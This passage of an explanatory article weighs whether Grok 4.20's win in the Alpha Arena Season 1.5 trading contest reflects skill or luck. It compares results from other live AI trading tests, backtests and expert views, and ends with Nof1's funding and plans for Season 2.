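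Chance alone could explain how far Grok's best account finished above the average of its four accounts. The best of four accounts with the same expected return is on average 1.03 standard deviations above their mean. With a standard deviation of 28% per account, that is a gap of 29 points if the accounts are independent and about 21 points if their correlation is 0.5. The actual gap was 24 points. On 3 December it was 35 points, which is larger but not remarkable.

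The results of a single account are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because all of them are consistent with one large gain and few trades. Grok's archived reasoning might help a little, for example if its lead comes up repeatedly in decisions not to trade. But a model's stated reason is not always the real one, and nobody knows what Grok would have done in the same hours without the ranking.

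### Repeated runs and control accounts

Wang's backtests compare each decision with 1,000 alternatives in which a random stock from the same sector replaces the chosen one on the same day. Researchers could run a similar test on the public records of Season 1.5, without any new trading. They would keep the time, size and duration of each of Grok's trades, pick the contract and direction at random, and count how many of the random versions earned as much as Grok did. This would replace the guesses about volatility and correlation with the actual prices from those weeks.

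To test the effect of the ranking, Nof1 would have to run many copies of Grok over the same days and randomly show each copy no ranking, a ranking with Grok in the lead or a ranking with Grok far behind. The best measures to compare would be leverage, position size and the number of orders, which depend much less on luck than profit does.

A contest between models also needs a control. *CEO Arena* (2026), in which language models run competing companies in a simulated market, starts with a line-up of eight models. It then repeats the simulation eight times, each time replacing a different model with a fixed rule, and runs all nine line-ups with three random seeds. In further runs, the replacement is a company that takes no action. Alpha Arena could easily add similar accounts: one that never trades, one that holds the Nasdaq contract at the models' average leverage, and several that trade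 at random. Sina reports that Nof1 plans longer tests with buy-and-hold and simple momentum strategies as controls.

Extra copies over the same two weeks would not settle whether Grok can make money, because they would all depend on the same market. With n accounts, the standard deviation of their average return is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With σ at 28% and a correlation of 0.5, this never falls below 20%, however many accounts there are. Only data from new periods can reduce it further. Recall's *In the Arena*, the newsletter of another trading competition, likewise says that "a single run proves nothing" in announcing a repeat of one week's contest with the same models, asset and set-up.

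One repeat of the contest would not be nearly enough to show that Grok's result came from skill. Even if Grok really could earn 10% every two weeks, it would need about 20 seasons with four accounts each, or nine months of continuous trading, for its average return to be two standard deviations above zero. That rate would multiply its money twelvefold in a year. An edge half as large would take four times as long to detect. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, reports a similar result for predictions. Fifty rounds are plenty to tell its simulated agents from random guessing, but detecting their small differences from the market consensus would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

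## 2025 and 2026: how AI models traded in other live tests

By May 2026, the blog Flat Circle had tracked 11 public arenas in which AI models competed in markets. ThinkAdvisor reports that every arena had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two of them. Alpha Arena is presumably one of the 11, since Sina reports that the blog's comparison drew on Nof1's public archive.

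A profitable model in every arena is weak evidence of skill, because each arena enters several models. Suppose that each has eight, and that each model independently has a 30% chance of making a profit. The chance that an arena has at least one profitable model is then

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

and all 11 arenas would have one about half the time. It is more informative to see whether a model that led one test also leads the next.

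### Grok 4.20 after Alpha Arena

Grok 4.20 soon traded real money again, on the prediction exchange Kalshi. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price is roughly the probability that traders give the event. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade from 12 January to 9 March 2026, in contracts on subjects such as stock indices, the weather and sport. The models could search the web and keep notes, but they could not borrow or put more than 15% of an account into one market.

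One entrant traded under the name "mystery-model-alpha", which the organisers later identified as a saved version (checkpoint) of Grok 4.20. By 6 February it had made 15.5%, more than its average gain in Season 1.5. Eight days later it was down 4.4%, though still ahead of the other five models. It finished second with a loss of 20.0%, behind the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7, which lost 16.0%. All six models lost money, and Grok had the largest fall from its peak, at 30.9%. The organisers disclosed that the model was Grok despite its loss.

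From 9 February the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, another prediction exchange, where they could search for markets themselves. Grok made 18 trades and lost 1.85%, finishing fifth of six. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 71.4% of its settled positions won, the highest share of any model. With so few trades, that means either five out of seven or ten out of 14. A trader can also win most positions and still lose money. Someone who buys a contract at 80 cents gains 20 cents if it pays out and loses 80 if it doesn't, so they have to be right 80% of the time to break even.

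The six Polymarket accounts lost 1.1% on average, while the Kalshi accounts lost about 12% between 14 February and 9 March. The models may have chosen better markets on Polymarket or risked less money there. Grok 4.1 Fast, xAI's other entrant, made no trades on Polymarket and had the best result of the six.

Grok 4.20 was also one of the five models in LiveMACE, a simulated-money test that Zhao and colleagues ran in April and May 2026. The models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American stocks at live prices, making decisions every four hours. The base set-up gave them a fixed set of tools. Other set-ups added a much larger set of tools, a memory of past experience, a list of trading rules or a team of cooperating agents. There are results for Grok in every set-up except the one with a team of agents.

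| Test | Money | Grok 4.20's return | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena Season 1.5, official finish | real | +12.11% | 1st of 8 |
| Kalshi | real | −20.0% | 2nd of 6 |
| Polymarket | real | −1.85% | 5th of 6 |
| LiveMACE, base | simulated | −2.07% | 5th of 5 |
| LiveMACE, more tools | simulated | +7.79% | 1st of 4 |
| LiveMACE, memory | simulated | +0.84% | 4th of 5 |
| LiveMACE, trading rules | simulated | +3.09% | 5th of 5 |

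In the six later results, Grok came first once, second once, and last or next to last four times, so its lead in Season 1.5 did not carry over reliably to other markets. These results do not show that the earlier win was luck, because the assets, harnesses and possibly the version of Grok were different, and forecasting the weather takes different skills from trading stocks.

Grok's one later first place is hard to attribute to good tool use. About a third of its tool calls were invalid or achieved nothing, and it had the lowest overall tool-use score of the four models with that set-up. In that test, 21 of the 23 accounts made money, in a month when holding the assets also made money.

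### The University of Hong Kong's currency trial

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a trial of ten models that began in April 2026. Each model had $100,000 to trade major currency pairs, the S&P index and precious metals, with the same tools and leverage settings and no prescribed strategy. After six weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus was up 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 was down 15.1%, though one passage of the announcement lists Kimi K2.5 as having the strongest return instead. The school refers to live market data but does not say that the $100,000 was real money.

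xAI's model in this trial was Grok 4.1 Fast, not Grok 4.20. It made only about 200 trades, while DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000. Grok finished outside the top three, which were Qwen, Kimi and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, each with between 500 and 800 trades. Grok 4.1 Fast had also traded least of the six models on Kalshi, where its 129 trades lost 30.8%, the worst result in the field. These results count against the idea that Grok won Season 1.5 because it traded so little.

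Qwen models have finished first in two contests but did poorly in between. Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena's first season, which was in cryptocurrency, and then lost 41% in New Baseline. In LiveMACE it came first in the base set-up, with 6.83%, and last when it had a memory, with 0.33%. DeepSeek's results have varied as much, from second place in Alpha Arena's first season to last in Hong Kong.

Nof1's objection to simulated trading also applies to some of these comparisons. Kalshi frequently rejected the live models' orders because nobody would take the other side at their price. But when Zhang and colleagues tested four newer models with simulated money for three days, every order went through. Simulated results are therefore likely to overstate a model's performance in a thinly traded market. The difference should be slight for small orders of shares in large American companies.

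### Whether the model or the agent around it matters more

Most contests give every model the same harness, so they cannot show how much the harness contributes. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied both the model and the harness in *When Agents Trade*. Their Agent Market Arena ran four agent designs with five language models on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. One design was a single agent with a memory, and another copied a trading firm, with agents acting as analysts who report to researchers and a trader. Each design decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold in a simulated portfolio.

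After two months, Qian and colleagues concluded that changing the agent's design altered the results more than changing the model. But their figures for the single agent show that the model mattered a lot too. On Tesla, the agent returned 40.8% with GPT-4.1 and 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On BioMarin, it gained 3.8% with GPT-4.1 and lost 13.9% with Gemini. Buying and holding Tesla would have returned 46.9%, but the researchers rated the GPT-4.1 agent as better because its Sharpe ratio was 6.47, against 6.00 for holding. That difference is small compared with the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over two months, which is about 2.4.

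LiveMACE allows a similar comparison with newer models. A model's return differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points between its best and worst set-ups, while the best and worst models within one set-up were an average of 4.4 points apart. This supports Qian and colleagues only weakly, because each figure comes from a single run, and runs of the same model with the same design differed by about as much in Wang's backtests.

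*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that users funded with real ether in February and March 2026. Every agent ran Qwen3-235B and traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that owe their value mostly to internet jokes and fashion. The system called each agent about 100 times a day for 21 days. The study found that the system around the model, including the settings and instructions, determined how the agents behaved. If so, a ranking like Alpha Arena's partly measures how well each model suits Nof1's harness.

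### Trading results and ordinary benchmark scores

*LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, found that high scores on conventional benchmarks did not carry over to trading. HKU Business School reports that its own earlier rankings of the models' reasoning did not carry over either. Nof1 had made a similar argument for testing models in markets.

Noise could produce this mismatch even if better reasoning did lead to better trading. If the benchmark score is exact, then

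observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences in return that is not chance)

If the true correlation were 0.8 and chance accounted for 90% of the differences in return, the observed correlation would be only about 0.25, which would be hard to detect with ten models.

Other live tests have varied the information available to the models. In *AI-Trader* (2025), six models traded American stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and had to search for and check information themselves. The stock arena in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) opened on 19 November 2025, the day before Season 1.5 officially began. Its agents made hourly decisions about American stocks and funds with $10,000 of simulated money. The paper concludes that models that can explain financial concepts well often miss important events and fail to turn their knowledge into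 profitable trades.

### Longer backtests with newer models

Wang's study covers far more trading than any of the contests, with 91 runs, but it is not a live test. Its six models, none larger than mid-size, traded 56 large American stocks in 2020, in 2022 and from January to November 2026, without leverage or short positions. They include GPT-5.6 Luna, whose training data run to February 2026, and Claude Haiku 5.5, whose training data run to June 2026.

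To separate stock-picking from the general rise or fall of the market, Wang splits each return into parts:

return above cash = β × market return above cash + returns from style + alpha

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the account moves with the market. A portfolio that is half in cash, for example, loses about half as much as the market when prices fall, which takes no skill at picking stocks. "Style" covers leanings that any investor could copy cheaply, such as holding growth stocks or recent winners. Alpha is the return that remains after subtracting the effects of the market and style.

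No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In 2026 the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500, returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%. However, the typical standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2% a year, so an alpha would have to be roughly 14% a year to be distinguishable from chance. A smaller real edge could easily go undetected in a single run.

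All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with positive news, yet the news score had almost no relation to the next week's return. Wang then removed the headlines for two of the models and, in other runs, gave them headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change made their returns measurably worse. This evidence suggests that news, one of Nof1's main additions for Season 1.5, may have done little to improve the models' choice of stocks there.

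The models did follow instructions about risk. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain cut the share it held in stocks by 30 percentage points, and the share fell in all six comparisons. This is consistent with the smaller losses in Monk Mode.

After another contest, in which 14 model instances traded a single asset with real money, Recall judged that the leading models were not ready to trade unsupervised, but that some could recognise a crash. In Wang's replay of 2020, the models did sell as the market fell, but much of the selling came too late, and they missed most of the rebound. They held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

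*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system that combines language-model analysts with momentum rules, which favour stocks that have recently risen. Its simulated account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, against 14.4% for SPY, but had a larger fall along the way. During that period the account ran on fixed fallback rules in place of the models' analysis, so the return did not come from a language model.

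### Where the experts disagree

Azhang thinks that language models cannot make money on their own. He considers them good at research and at choosing tools, but bad at weighing analysts' ratings, trades by company insiders and changes in sentiment. Wang's finding about news supports this view. Azhang recommends an elaborate harness and a data platform, which his company is building.

The evidence for the remedy is mixed. In LiveMACE, the larger set of tools raised three models' returns by 2 to 10 percentage points and lowered Qwen's by 4. Most models in Season 1.5 were not profitable even with the extra data.

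Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, puts more of the blame on the tests. He told ThinkAdvisor that most are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions, and that the agents lack proprietary research and trade on worse terms than professionals. He expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund. This is plausible, but better data would not help a model that cannot tell which data matter. Moran co-founded YipitData, which sells the kind of data he thinks the agents lack.

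Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, considers the public results "indistinguishable from random". In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, he argues that professional quantitative trading requires separate skills in finding signals, building portfolios and controlling costs. In his view, firms never publish many of the practical techniques, so even a more capable model with web search would have to work them out for itself. He thinks that is possible, and that outsiders might manage it before established funds do.

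He also expects anyone who succeeds to keep quiet, because a strategy earns more in a large market than its owner could gain from publicity. If he is right, the lack of a lasting public winner doesn't show whether any private trader has succeeded, since the public would see no winner in either case.

xAI sells AI models, and it could earn more from customers attracted by a famous win than from trading in a small market. Musk's publicity for Grok's result therefore does not show that he thought the edge was temporary.

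### Forecasting company earnings

Language models have done better at predicting whether companies' earnings will beat or miss estimates, a narrower task than trading. Intelligent Alpha, a firm whose fund relies on language models, has ten of them make these predictions using financial filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of company calls, economic data and up to ten web searches. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT was right 68% of the time for the fourth quarter of 2025, the best result so far. Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, says the models tend to improve with each release.

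This task does not require a model to decide when to buy, how much to stake or when to sell. It gives many results at once, but even 100 independent forecasts would leave a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The 68% needs a baseline, because a forecaster who always picks the more common direction will be right more than half the time. Luck probably also contributed to the 68%, since it is the highest of ten models' scores.

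A correct earnings forecast does not always make a profitable trade, because the share price already reflects what investors expect. Wang's data give a rough idea of what such forecasts might be worth. One simple rule buys a stock after a headline reports better earnings than expected or a raised outlook, and shorts it after the opposite. When the rule traded at the next opening price, after the news was public, it lost 0.07% per trade. When a deliberate error let it trade before headlines that came out in the evening, those trades gained 1.03% each. For a forecaster who is right 68% of the time, that suggests

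(0.68 − 0.32) × 1.03% ≈ 0.37% per trade

before costs. This is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the forecasts are just as accurate for the surprises that move prices most, which are the hardest to predict.

### Nof1's funding and Season 2

SUI Group and Karatage Opportunities, part of a London hedge fund group, led Nof1's $15 million funding round in May 2026. SUI Group invested $3 million. Karatage owns 5.63% of SUI Group, and Karatage's two founders are SUI Group's chairman and chief investment officer. SUI Group says its independent directors approved the investment. It hopes to use Nof1's models to earn returns on its reserves.

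Nof1 intends to run Season 2 of Alpha Arena before it launches its agent-building platform for ordinary investors. The models will be able to search the web, reason for longer, use more data and take several steps before a decision. Nof1 also wants to enter its own models, which will be the main subject of the season, according to Sina. It plans experiments that vary the reasoning time of a single model to test whether more reasoning makes its trading steadier.

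Season 2 had not begun by 27 November 2026, a year after the launch of Season 1.5. When it does, Nof1 will set the rules for a contest that includes its own models, shortly before it starts selling a product built on them. The result would be easier to trust if Nof1 published the rules, the closing date and the full list of accounts before the first trade.
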